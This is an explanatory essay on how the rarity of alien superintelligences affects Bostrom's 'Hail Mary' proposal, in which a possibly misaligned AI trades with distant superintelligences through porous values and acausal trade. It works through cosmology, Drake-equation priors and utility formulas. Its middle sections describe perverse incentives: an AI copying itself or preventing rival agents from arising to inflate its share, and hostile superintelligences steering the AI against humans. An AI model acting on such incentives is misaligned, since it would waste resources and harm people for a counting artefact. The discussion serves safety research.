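# Estimating the expected weight of alien superintelligences from the rarity of intelligent life

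## Hubble volumes, superintelligences and sums over distant agents

A superintelligence is an agent, of any origin, that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Some proposals in the philosophy of artificial intelligence and in ethics ask an agent on Earth to take account of superintelligences elsewhere in the universe, including ones so distant that no signal will ever pass between them and us. Each proposal involves a utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number), a theory of value or a bargain, part of which combines something over many distant agents, such as what they prefer or what they build. That part is the aggregated term. How large it can be depends on how often intelligent life arises and produces superintelligence, and that frequency is uncertain by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

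Suppose an agent is meant to care what superintelligences across the universe do. If one arises per galaxy, a Hubble volume (a sphere about 14 billion light-years in radius) holds about ten billion of them. If one arises per 10^200 Hubble volumes, there is almost certainly none close enough for light from Earth ever to reach. How much does the agent's concern add up to in each case, and how much should it add up to when nobody knows which case is true?

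### The regions of space

Cosmologists distinguish several spheres centred on the Earth. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculated their sizes under the standard model of cosmology, in which constant dark energy accelerates the expansion of space. The table lists four of these spheres, with volumes derived from Ord's radii and numbers of galaxies derived from his density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube with sides of a million light-years.

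| Region | What it covers | Radius (billion light-years) | Volume (Hubble volumes) | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble volume | Galaxies that recede from us more slowly than light | 14.4 | 1 | 11 billion |
| Affectable universe | Whatever something sent from Earth now could ever reach | 16.5 | 1.5 | 17 billion |
| Observable universe | Whatever has had time to send light to us | 46.4 | 33.5 | 400 billion |
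| Ultimately observable universe | Whatever our descendants could ever see, if they travelled | 79.4 | 168 | 2 trillion |

The radius of the Hubble volume is c/H0, where c is the speed of light and H0 is the Hubble constant, the present rate at which space expands. Galaxies at its edge recede from us at the speed of light, and many authors have wrongly concluded that we can never see or reach anything beyond it. Ord explains that the space a light ray has already crossed keeps expanding behind it, so a ray that is far enough out also recedes from us faster than light and can overtake some of the galaxies beyond the edge. A chapter of the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) also describes the Hubble sphere as "not strictly a horizon". Estimates of how often life arises use the Hubble volume only as a unit, like a cubic metre.

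The observable universe is larger than its age of 13.8 billion years might suggest, because space expanded while the light was travelling. The affectable universe is about 4.5 per cent of it by volume. That figure assumes that dark energy stays constant. However, *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (Giarè, Lee and Di Valentino, 2026) found that current data lean towards dark energy that changes with time. According to Ord, only a finite number of galaxies would be within reach as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. If the acceleration stopped for good, that limit would disappear.

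Authors do not always distinguish these terms. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011), in *Applications of Bayesian model averaging*, stated a minimum size of the universe in "Hubble spheres", meaning volumes as large as the observable universe. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a Center on Long-Term Risk study of civilisations that spread between galaxies, also uses the volume of the observable universe as its unit. One of its scenarios has about 7,000 such civilisations per unit, or roughly 200 per Hubble volume. Confusing the two units changes a figure by a factor of about 34, which matters when comparing two authors but very little to the overall estimate, since one superintelligence per galaxy and one per 10^200 Hubble volumes differ by 210 orders of magnitude.

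### How many Hubble volumes there are

None of these spheres is the whole universe. Ord reports that cosmologists generally expect the pattern of galaxies to continue outside them much as it does inside. How far it continues depends on the curvature of space, which they express by a number, Ω_K. If Ω_K is negative, space is closed, which means it curves back on itself like the surface of a ball and has a finite volume. If Ω_K is zero, space is flat and the angles of a large triangle add up to 180 degrees. If it is positive, space is open. Flat and open space are both infinite in the simplest models, but a flat space can also join up with itself, so that a traveller who kept going straight would eventually return to the start, and such a space can be finite.

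A closed universe has a radius of curvature R = (c/H0)/√|Ω_K| and a volume of 2π²R³. This is about 4.7 × |Ω_K|^(−3/2) Hubble volumes, where a Hubble volume is a sphere of radius c/H0. With Ω_K = −0.001 there would be about 150,000 Hubble volumes, and with Ω_K = −0.00001 about 150 million. The number grows without limit as the curvature approaches zero, so a universe that looks flat is probably either very large or infinite.

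Most measurements put the curvature close to zero. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), from the South Pole Telescope team, combined observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the hot early universe, with a survey of distances to galaxies, and obtained 0.0027 ± 0.0012. Giarè and colleagues also found the data compatible with a flat universe, with a mild preference for an open one (2.2 standard deviations) that weakens considerably if dark energy is allowed to vary. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (Turner, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) left out the microwave background and used measurements of exploding stars and the recent expansion of space. Its main results were much larger, between 0.22 and 0.33, but the error bars were wide, and the paper treats these hints of an open universe as inconclusive. Earlier data from the Planck satellite had pointed towards a closed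 universe. Whether the universe is flat or open makes little difference to counting Hubble volumes, since both kinds are infinite in the simplest models.

A closed universe remains possible, but estimates of its minimum size depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Vardanyan and colleagues put the minimum at 251 observable universes, or about 8,400 Hubble volumes, with 99 per cent probability. They assigned some of the probability to flat models. *How flat can you get?* (2009), by the same team, gave a more cautious limit of about five observable universes.

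Such limits fall far short of 10^200 Hubble volumes. A closed universe of that size would have a curvature of about −10^−133, which no instrument could tell from zero. The South Pole Telescope team add that inflation, a brief phase of extremely rapid expansion in the early universe, should have left less curvature than present experiments can detect. The belief that space extends so far therefore rests on theory and on extrapolation from the part we see. If space is infinite and galaxies fill all of it, an event that happens once per 10^200 Hubble volumes happens infinitely often. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites the physicist Max Tegmark's estimate that, in a flat universe, an exact duplicate of our own Hubble volume lies some 10^(10^115) metres away. That is far outside a sphere of 10^200 Hubble volumes, which has a radius of only about 10^93 metres.

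### Bostrom's proposal

The question of how much such rare agents should count came up in a proposal for making artificial intelligence safer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). Programmers could give a superintelligent AI a simple goal, such as calculating digits of π, but an AI that pursued this with superhuman ability would probably not be safe. A goal such as doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer might turn out well, but nobody knows how to write it as a program. In case programmers don't solve this problem in time, Bostrom suggested a fallback he called a Hail Mary, after the long, desperate pass in American football. The AI would have a reason to follow the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, some of which may have values close to human ones.

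In earlier versions of the idea, the AI would copy the physical structures that alien superintelligences build, or do what they would tell it to do if asked. Programmers would then have to define what counts as a good copy, or how to find an alien agent in the AI's model of the world and question it. Bostrom's new version uses trade. Besides its main goal, the AI values the existence of an easily made token, which he calls a "cookie", in every Hubble volume. The token could be a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI cannot make tokens that far away, but a superintelligence already there can do so with very few resources, and in return it gains some influence over what the AI does at home. Bostrom calls such a goal a porous value, meaning that it extends over a huge region, each distant agent can easily satisfy it in its own part, and plenty of room remains for other aims.

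The scheme is meant for cases where the AI's main goal has gone wrong. An AI that cares only about making paperclips has no reason to spare the people around it. Adding a porous value gives it a reason to please distant superintelligences, and if some of these care about the civilisations that create superintelligences, they can use their influence to help the people of Earth. They need not know anything about those people, because the local AI does. Bostrom argues that a little influence would be enough. In his example, the AI controls 10^11 galaxies and would give up as many as 10^9 of them to persuade one per cent of alien superintelligences to make the token. If the aliens capture one per cent of that gain, one per cent of them have any human-friendly values, and those values carry one per cent of the weight in their decisions, a thousand galaxies would still be used to benefit humans.

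The parties to this bargain can never exchange a message, so Bostrom relies on what philosophers and computer scientists call acausal trade. LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, defines this in its entry *acausal trade* as a trade in which each of two agents predicts what the other wants and does it, although they may have no means of affecting each other and no direct evidence that the other exists. The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A player who knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way can expect them both to make the same choice, and so has a reason to cooperate. Acausal trade extends this to agents who differ but can model each other well. In Bostrom's case, a distant superintelligence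 works out that civilisations like ours may build AIs that give something in return for tokens, so it makes some tokens. Our AI works out that distant superintelligences will make tokens if AIs like itself give something in return, so it does. The distant agent also has to guess what the token is, which Bostrom thinks is feasible because a superintelligence could try an enormous number of candidates using few resources.

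One objection is that either side could take the benefit and give nothing back. According to the LessWrong entry, a partner who predicts well enough would foresee the cheating and not contribute. This requires very accurate prediction between agents who have never met, and the EA Forum, a site of the effective altruism movement, describes acausal trade as "speculative". Even if the reasoning is sound, the bargain depends on how common superintelligences are, because each agent must estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists and, on the LessWrong account, should scale its effort to that probability.

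Bostrom noticed that the scheme could fail if superintelligences are rare. If the AI values the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a token, and only one volume in 10^200 contains a superintelligence, then all the superintelligences together can raise that fraction by at most 10^−200, which is negligible next to the AI's main goal. He considered having the AI value the fraction of superintelligences that make a token instead, which avoids this problem but creates others.

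### Existence, number, density and share

The two versions give such different results because they depend on different facts about the universe. Whether any alien superintelligence exists is a separate question from how many there are, how many there are per Hubble volume, or what share of them do some particular thing. The usual count includes only independently originating superintelligences, meaning those that no other superintelligence caused to exist, so an agent does not raise the total by copying itself. Their average number per Hubble volume is the density, λ. One superintelligence per galaxy gives a λ of about 10^10, and one per 10^200 Hubble volumes gives a λ of 10^−200.

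In a hypothetical small universe of 1,000 Hubble volumes, four superintelligences have arisen independently, each in a different volume, and three of them make the token. The table shows how changes to this universe affect the four quantities.

| Universe | Does any exist? | Number | Density (λ) | Share making the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Yes | 4 | 0.004 | 75% |
| Ten times larger, with superintelligences equally common | Yes | 40 | 0.004 | 75% |
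| Ten times larger, with no additional superintelligences | Yes | 4 | 0.0004 | 75% |
| Original size, but two of the three stop making the token | Yes | 4 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Original size, with no superintelligences | No | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

An AI that values the total number of tokens would value the second universe ten times as much as the original. One that values the fraction of volumes with a token would value those two equally, and the third a tenth as much. An AI that values the share would value the first three equally. Its programmers would also have to add a rule for the empty universe in the last row, where the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

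Whether superintelligences exist also depends on the region considered. If they arise independently of one another, a region of V Hubble volumes contains λV of them on average, and the probability that it contains at least one is 1 − e^(−λV). In the invented universe, the chance that a region the size of our affectable universe contains one is about 0.6 per cent, although four certainly exist in the universe as a whole. With a λ of 10^−200, the chance that the ultimately observable universe contains one is about 10^−198, but a universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes would contain about a thousand. Ord similarly argues that if no alien life has arisen in the observable universe, it follows only that we cannot detect any now. To conclude that humanity could never interact with aliens, we would need to know that the ultimately observable universe contains none.

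### The steps of the estimate

The estimate mainly uses the density, λ, because the expected number and the chance of existence both follow from it for a fixed volume. The share needs separate assumptions about how superintelligences behave. One first chooses what to add up, then assigns prior probabilities to the possible values of λ and adjusts them for the facts that we exist and that we see no alien civilisation. The adjustment for our existence depends on which rule of reasoning one uses (the self-sampling assumption, the self-indication assumption or anthropic decision theory). The weight W(λ) is the most that distant agents can change the aggregated term at a given density, and averaging it over the remaining uncertainty gives the expected weight. If the universe is infinite, the sums may be infinite too, and the calculation then needs further rules to give an answer.

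## Choosing what to add up: volumes, agents or shares

An aggregated term can count regions of space, agents, or the share of agents that do something. Depending on that choice, the density of superintelligences can determine almost all of the term's size or almost none of it. Bostrom examined several options for his fallback AI, which pursues a main goal and also wants distant superintelligences to make tokens. He combined the two aims in a formula that can be used to calculate how much the AI would give up to get the tokens.

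### The combined utility function

When the AI's success at its main goal is zero or above, its overall utility is

U = U1(1 + γU2) + εU2

- U is the number that the AI tries to make as large as possible.
- U1 measures success at the main goal, for example the number of paperclips.
- U2 measures success at the porous value, from 0 (no tokens) to 1 (as many as possible). This is the aggregated term.
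- γ (gamma) sets the importance of the porous value relative to the main goal.
- ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that gives the AI some reason to want tokens even if U1 is zero.

The advantage of multiplying is that, with γ = 0.1, raising U2 from 0 to 1 raises U by 10 per cent, however large U1 is. If the formula added 0.1 × U2 to U1 instead, tokens would barely matter to an AI that could make 10^40 paperclips, since all the tokens together would be worth a tenth of a paperclip.

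If U1 is negative, multiplying it by a larger number lowers it, so the AI would want fewer tokens. For that case, Bostrom uses U = U1(1 + γ − γU2) + εU2. With U1 at −100 and γ at 0.1, U rises from −110 with no tokens to about −100 with all of them.

The formula also limits how much the AI would give up to raise U2 from 0 to some value W. If U1 grows in proportion to the resources the AI devotes to it, and we ignore ε, the AI would give up at most a fraction γW/(1 + γW) of its resources. With γ = 0.1 and W = 1, that is one eleventh, or about 9 per cent.

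This leaves open how to measure U2. In Bostrom's rarity example, U2 is the fraction of Hubble volumes with a token and can rise only to 10^−200 (the paper puts a superintelligence in "one in 10^−200" volumes, evidently a slip for one in 10^200). If the AI can reach a U1 of 100, the tokens add 10^−199 to that. An AI with 10^11 galaxies would give up at most 10^−190 of a galaxy for them, which is far less than one atom, since a large galaxy has very roughly 10^68 atoms.

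Bostrom concludes that a good term must not waste incentive power. The AI should remain willing to trade across a wide range of possible universes, including those where intelligent life is very rare. He adds that the term must not create perverse incentives, meaning reasons to do something wasteful or harmful just to change the count.

### Five ways of counting

The table compares five candidates for the aggregated term in a hypothetical finite universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes. A maker is a superintelligence that makes the token. Each number is the weight W(λ), the change in the term if every superintelligence makes the token instead of none. The numbers assume that superintelligences arise independently and do not copy themselves.

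| What the term measures | λ = 10^−200 | λ = 10^−2 | λ = 1 | λ = 100 | What it rewards besides making a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of volumes with at least one maker | 10^−200 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 1 | Carrying tokens into empty volumes |
| Total number of makers | 1,000 | 10^201 | 10^203 | 10^205 | Copying oneself |
| Share of all superintelligences that are makers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Copying oneself and preventing rivals |
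| Share of independently originating superintelligences that are makers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Preventing rivals |
| Share of the 100 nearest independently originating superintelligences that are makers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Preventing nearer agents, to get into the nearest 100 |

The fraction of volumes with at least one superintelligence is 1 − e^(−λ). When λ is small this almost equals λ, so making superintelligences ten times rarer cuts the weight to about a tenth. At a λ of 1 the fraction is only 0.63, because by chance some volumes contain several superintelligences and 37 per cent contain none. At a λ of 100 practically every volume has a potential maker, but one maker per volume is enough, so the others add no weight. A superintelligence could also carry tokens into neighbouring volumes, but this would multiply the weight by a small factor at most, because a region the size of our affectable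 universe is only about 1.5 Hubble volumes.

The total number of makers, λ times the number of volumes, has no upper limit, whereas U2 must stay between 0 and 1. If programmers put the total into the formula anyway, an AI that expected 10^205 makers would give up almost everything it had for tokens. Dividing the total by the number of volumes gives λ, which is again tiny when superintelligences are rare. Programmers could instead divide by a fixed number such as a million and cap the result at 1. In the hypothetical universe, that would give a weight of 0.001 at the lowest density and 1 at the others. This method would work only if the programmers had roughly guessed how many superintelligences exist.

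The three shares have a weight of 1 at every density in the table, since a share can move from 0 to 1 whether it concerns a thousand agents or 10^205. They still require at least one other superintelligence to exist. In the hypothetical universe, this is practically certain even at a λ of 10^−200, because the chance that none exists is e^(−1000), or about 10^−434. In a closed universe of 150,000 Hubble volumes, the chance that at least one exists at that density is about 10^−195. With nobody to trade with, the AI would just pursue its main goal. A share therefore makes the term independent of the density only if the universe is large enough. If the universe is infinite, we also need a rule for defining a share of infinitely many agents.

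When the AI averages W(λ) over the possible densities, the fraction of volumes and the shares can therefore give very different results.

### Copies and rivals

Shares solve the problem of rarity but give superintelligences a reason to copy themselves. If four superintelligences each have a quarter of the weight and one makes 96 copies of itself, it and its copies become 97 of 100 superintelligences and hold 97 per cent of the weight. The other three have the same incentive, and if all four make equally many copies, each, counted with its copies, is back at a quarter of the weight but has fewer resources.

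Bostrom fears that such a contest could consume as many resources as the winners stand to gain. Economists call this rent-seeking. In a simple model, each of n equal contestants receives a share of the prize proportional to its spending, and together they spend (n − 1)/n of the prize. Four contestants would waste 75 per cent of the prize, and a hundred would waste 99 per cent.

Democracy would face a similar problem if people could be copied. *Ideas wanted*, a discussion post about a world of uploads (human minds running as software), asks what would happen to "one person, one vote". One answer would be to give each person a single vote at birth, which any later copies would have to share.

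For superintelligences, Bostrom's remedy is a filter, or a test for which agents count. His origin filter counts only superintelligences that originated independently, so copies add nothing. It also excludes those that another superintelligence created indirectly, for example by seeding planets with life in the hope that some would eventually produce more superintelligences.

One perverse incentive remains, because an agent can also increase its share by preventing others from arising. If one of four superintelligences prevented another from arising, its own weight would rise from a quarter to a third. Our own AI might have this incentive too. If three of the four make the token, preventing the fourth from arising would raise the share that make it from 75 to 100 per cent.

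Bostrom thinks this flaw would do less harm than copying, since an AI can rarely prevent events so far away. A region of 1.5 Hubble volumes contains on average 0.015 superintelligences if λ is 10^−2, and about 150 if λ is 100. Even preventing all 150 would hardly change anyone's share in the hypothetical universe, because 10^205 others would remain. The incentive matters more if the universe is small, or if the AI believes it might influence distant places in ways that present physics does not allow for. Bostrom mentions an AI that tries to stop new "baby universes" from forming. Even a small probability that this is possible could affect its behaviour.

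He therefore considers excluding every agent that our AI could have affected, including those it could have prevented from existing. This slightly raises the chance that no agent qualifies. In a universe of 1,000 Hubble volumes, the exclusion would remove about 0.15 per cent of the space, and in larger universes less. The exclusion stops our AI from gaining by preventing other agents from existing, though an alien superintelligence could still gain by doing this to its own neighbours.

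Filters could also favour agents that are more likely to care about humans. For example, Bostrom imagines admitting AIs that began as something like emulations of brains and rejecting those that came from genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution by repeatedly varying and selecting programs. Another filter might use how long a civilisation took to create its AI after some milestone in its history. A filter that admitted only AIs with human-friendly values would be more direct, but seems very hard to program.

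To choose such a filter, programmers would need some idea of what distant agents value. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that we can get at least weak evidence about this. The filter also lowers the density of agents that count. If superintelligences are rare and one in a thousand passes the filter, the fraction of volumes with a qualifying maker falls by a factor of about a thousand. A share can still move from 0 to 1, as long as some agents qualify.

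A term could also weight agents by when they exist. Bostrom notes that an AI that values earlier events more would be especially keen to trade with superintelligences that arose before it. With exponential discounting at 1 per cent a year, however, a token made a billion years earlier would count about 10^(4.3 million) times as much, which would overwhelm even a factor of 10^200. Such an AI might become obsessed with improbable theories under which it could trade with extremely early agents. Bostrom instead suggests a discount that levels off.

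### When superintelligences are too common

There can also be too many superintelligences for trade to work. Our AI has a limited amount of influence to give away, so the more agents share it, the less each receives. This does no harm while the number is moderate, because a token takes very little to provide. But if the number grows far enough, each agent's share falls to what it takes to provide a single token, and nobody gains from the trade.

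A rough calculation shows how many agents that takes. Suppose the AI has 10^11 galaxies and γ is 0.1, so that it would trade away up to about 10^10 galaxies to raise the share of makers from 0 to 1. With a thousand superintelligences, each could receive up to ten million galaxies. If a one-megabyte token needs about 10^10 atoms, or roughly a thousand atoms per bit, the galaxies offered would cover the atoms needed for up to about 10^68 agents. In the hypothetical universe, the number of superintelligences exceeds this limit at any λ above 10^−135. A universe could therefore have far too many superintelligences for the trade even if a typical Hubble volume almost certainly contained none.

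The limit is lower if the makers have to guess the token. Bostrom says a superintelligence could easily try a septillion (10^24) candidates. Making all of them would take 10^24 times the resources needed to make one, so the resources given in return would be enough for only about 10^44 agents.

Past the limit, Bostrom expects superintelligences to make the token only with some small probability, so that fewer of them share the payment. This does not seem to work with his own formula when U2 is a share. With n superintelligences, one extra maker raises U2 by 1/n. The AI would pay no more than that increase is worth to it, and this amount is the same however few others take part.

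His solution is to count only the tokens inside a catchment area. This could be a fixed volume of space, but programmers would have to define it in code and choose its size. On the figures above, a fixed area works if it contains at least one superintelligence and no more than 10^68. An area of 10^68 Hubble volumes would therefore suit densities from 10^−68 to 1, but at a λ of 10^−200 it would almost certainly be empty.

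Bostrom prefers an area containing the N closest AIs, which grows as their density falls. With N = 100, it would cover about 10^202 Hubble volumes at a λ of 10^−200 and one at a λ of 100. Closeness could include some rough measure of similarity to our AI as well as distance. He does not say how large N should be. If one superintelligence in a hundred has any human-friendly values, the chance that a group of 100 includes none of these is about 37 per cent. A group of a million would almost certainly include thousands of them, and each member of the group could still receive about 9,000 galaxies.

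Limiting the number also changes the incentive to prevent rivals from arising. If one of the nearest 100 superintelligences never arises, the next nearest takes its place and the others keep their weight of 1 per cent each. But a superintelligence just outside the group would gain a place by preventing one of those inside. To do so deliberately, it would have to know or guess that it was close to the boundary, and the rival would have to be within its reach.

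### Many AIs with tokens to offer influence for

If many civilisations build AIs with porous values, distant superintelligences will make many kinds of token to please them, whatever our AI does. Our AI could then free ride, since it has no reason to give anything in return for a token that will exist anyway. Not every AI can do this, because superintelligences would stop making tokens if no AI gave anything in return, but Bostrom thinks the remaining trade could be very small. The problem is worse because tokens take so few resources to make. A superintelligence that can make a septillion candidates may include the one our AI wants while trying to please someone else.

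To prevent this, programmers could add what Bostrom calls an exclusivity clause, under which a token counts only if a superintelligence made it specifically to trade with our AI. One version excludes any token that the superintelligence would have made even if our AI had valued a different kind. If a distant superintelligence makes six tokens of the right kind but would otherwise have made five, only the sixth satisfies the clause. If it would have made all six anyway, none does.

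Such a comparison is hard to define between places that cannot affect each other. Changing our AI's preferences would have no causal effect in a distant Hubble volume, so no token would ever pass. The comparison therefore has to include how a distant superintelligence predicts our AI's choices. But according to a LessWrong post about unusual agents, partners in acausal trade know only general statistics, such as the probability that life evolves, and cannot learn that one particular AI exists. A superintelligence might respond to how often AIs of a certain kind value a certain token, but it is unclear how one AI's preference could account for the sixth token.

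The choice of token also matters. Bostrom wants one that programmers can easily define and a superintelligence can make with few resources. Another superintelligence should be able to guess it, but a civilisation at our level should not, because it could not offer the same benefits in return. The token should also be unlikely to arise as a side effect of other work.

Bostrom gives a file containing the human genome, with some allowance for differences between people, as an example of a token that fails in both sparse and crowded universes. The choice is appealing because it seems to select partners with origins like ours, who might be more likely to care about humans. An alien AI whose creators had almost the same DNA could find the token by examining its own history, while any other AI would have virtually no chance of finding it.

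In a sparse universe, probably nobody else has DNA like ours, so nobody can find the token. A universe can be sparse in this sense even if it has an enormous number of civilisations. The human genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so there are about 10^(1.8 billion) possible sequences of that length. Natural selection does not produce sequences at random, and the definition would allow some variation, but 10^205 civilisations might still be far too few for a match.

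A universe with enough civilisations to include other species with our DNA would also include species with nearly every other plausible genome. Many of these civilisations would build AIs that want their own species' genome as a token. A superintelligence could then make almost any genome file and expect some AI somewhere to want it, even if the two had different origins. The token would therefore no longer pick out partners like us.

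### How many galaxies humans would get

Bostrom's estimate of a thousand galaxies for humans contains an error in its first step. With 10^11 galaxies and a γ of 0.1, he says, the AI would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to raise the share of makers by one percentage point. Starting from a share of zero, that increase multiplies U by only 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.001. The AI would therefore give up at most about 0.1 per cent of its galaxies, which is 10^8. His figure would be right if γ were 1. The error carries through to the end:

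| Step | Galaxies, as stated | Galaxies, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The most that the AI would give up | 10^9 | 10^8 |
| Aliens capture 1 per cent of the gain from trade | 10^7 | 10^6 |
| 1 per cent of them have some human-friendly values | 10^5 | 10^4 |
| Those values have 1 per cent of the weight in their decisions | 1,000 | 100 |

A hundred galaxies, at a hundred billion stars each, would still contain more than a thousand stars for each person alive today. The argument needs only that some human values are easy to satisfy with a small part of the available resources, and the correction does not change that. It also does not change the purpose of the scheme, which the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, described as increasing the probability of "an acceptable outcome".

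The three assumptions of 1 per cent are much less certain than the arithmetic. Together they reduce the amount by a factor of a million. The true factor could be far larger, but it would have to reach 10^19 to leave humans with the equivalent of only one star. Hostile values are a more serious difficulty. Bostrom assumes that the other superintelligences are, on balance, indifferent to humans. If enough of them wanted to harm us, they could use their influence over the AI to do so, and the net effect might be negative.

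The calculation also uses the share of independently originating superintelligences, so the result doesn't depend on their density, λ. If the AI instead valued the fraction of Hubble volumes containing the token, and every superintelligence made the token, humans would get about 10^4 × λ galaxies when superintelligences are rare. That is one galaxy at λ = 10^−4, one star at λ = 10^−15, and less than an atom when λ is below about 10^−72.

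## Setting a prior on how often intelligence arises

Nobody has found life that did not come from Earth, let alone an alien superintelligence. An estimate of the density, λ, therefore starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of λ based on what scientists know about planets, chemistry and evolution.

### The stages from star to superintelligence

The usual method divides the path to a superintelligence into stages and multiplies them:

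λ = S × p × f_life × f_int × f_super

- S is the number of stars per Hubble volume.
- p is the average number of suitable planets per star.
- f_life is the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts.
- f_int is the fraction of those on which an intelligent species evolves.
- f_super is the average number of independently originating superintelligences per intelligent species.

This is a variant of the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake used to estimate how many civilisations in our galaxy we could detect. His equation also includes the star formation rate and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable, because it counts civilisations that exist at the same time. The density omits both terms because it counts all superintelligences that arise, regardless of when.

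According to *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (Totani 2019), the observable universe contains about 10^22 stars, which makes about 3 × 10^20 per Hubble volume. If one star in ten has a suitable planet, there are 3 × 10^19 suitable planets per Hubble volume. Suppose life starts on one in a thousand of them, intelligence evolves on one in a thousand of those, and one intelligent species in ten produces a superintelligence. Then λ is 3 × 10^12, or one superintelligence per 100 million stars, which is about 1,000 in a galaxy of 10^11 stars like ours. For λ to be 10^−200, the fractions for life, intelligence and superintelligence would have to multiply to about 3 × 10^−220.

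Astronomy contributes little of the uncertainty about how often intelligence arises; the fractions of planets that develop life and then intelligence are far less certain. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) note that estimates of the fraction of stars with planets are converging on 1. Published figures for the number of Earth-like planets per star range from below 10^−12 to above 1, but much of that disagreement is about whether to count certain requirements for life in the definition of an Earth-like planet or in the probability that life begins there. If any rocky planet at the right distance from its star counts as suitable, the uncertainty shrinks to about two orders of magnitude.

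### Why multiplying best guesses misleads

Suppose a galaxy has 10 billion suitable planets, and biologists think two theories of life's origin are equally likely. On one theory, life starts on one planet in ten, and on the other, one in 10^30. Biologists are also evenly split on whether intelligence evolves on one living planet in ten or one in 10^30. Each fraction averages about 0.05, and multiplying both averages by the number of planets gives 25 million intelligent species.

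There is a 25 per cent chance that both optimistic theories are true, in which case the galaxy has about 100 million intelligent species. Otherwise, it almost certainly has none. The average of 25 million is correct, but it is a poor forecast because there is about a 75 per cent chance that the galaxy has no intelligent species.

Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which the factors are much less uncertain. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance that it has none would be 4 × 10^−44. But when they repeatedly drew the nine factors at random, the galaxy was empty in 21 per cent of cases, because a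 few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

### Distributions in place of best guesses

Sandberg and colleagues then applied this method to the Drake equation in two ways. They first collected dozens of published estimates of N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, which ran from 0.0003 to 100 million. By combining values for the separate factors at random from different authors, they obtained a distribution that reflects the disagreement in the literature. They also made a distribution from their own judgement of each factor:

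| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets with life | Separate model |
| Fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

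Within each range they used a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude the same probability, so a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" models the origin of life as a chance event, like radioactive decay. If x is the average number of times that life would start on a habitable planet, the fraction of planets with life is f_life = 1 − e^(−x). The value of x depends on how long the right conditions last, the volume of suitable material on the planet, and how often life starts in a given volume of it. The right conditions could last anywhere from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume is uncertain by at least 20 orders of magnitude, because the reactions may need a thin film of chemicals in a heated place, or concentrations far above the average.

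The rate per unit of volume is the least certain of the three. If life had to begin with one particular arrangement of many parts, the number of arrangements to try would grow exponentially with the number of parts, so a small uncertainty about the number of parts would make the rate extremely uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues took the total uncertainty to be about 200 orders of magnitude. They used a log-normal distribution, a bell curve for the logarithm of x, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. This puts about two thirds of the probability between 10^−50 and 10^50 and about 95 per cent between 10^−100 and 10^100.

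Differences within the upper half of that range hardly affect the answer, since f_life cannot exceed 1. Whether x is 10 or 10^50, nearly every habitable planet has life. The model therefore assigns a probability of about one half to life starting on most habitable planets, and spreads the other half over an immense range of lower values of f_life. Sandberg and colleagues say that they had no firm basis for the median and chose a high one to make their conclusion harder to reach.

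| Result | Values combined from the literature | Their own distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of civilisations in the galaxy | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median number | 100 | 0.32 |
| Probability that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Probability that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

These probabilities don't yet account for the fact that astronomers have found no other civilisation. They depend mostly on how often life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell only from 38 to 32 per cent.

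Their distributions also give a prior for λ if we leave out the lifetime of civilisations and use the range for detectability in place of the range for f_super. Under this prior, there is about a 63 per cent chance that Hubble volumes contain more than one superintelligence on average. The probability that λ is below 10^−200 is less than one in 100,000, because x would have to be more than four standard deviations below the median. Bostrom's example of one superintelligence per 10^200 volumes is therefore extreme even under a prior many readers would consider very wide.

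### Hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that the dates when life and intelligence arose on Earth help narrow the range much less than they seem to. He noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Evolution and the burning of stars are different processes, so there seemed to be no reason why they should take similar amounts of time. If evolution typically needed far less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it typically needs far more, most planets never produce intelligent life, and the few that do must produce it before the star makes the planet uninhabitable. Carter concluded that the second explanation was better and that observers like us are rare.

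Carter attributed the rarity of intelligent life to hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that he initially proposed only two: the origin of the genetic code and the last great advance in the development of the brain.

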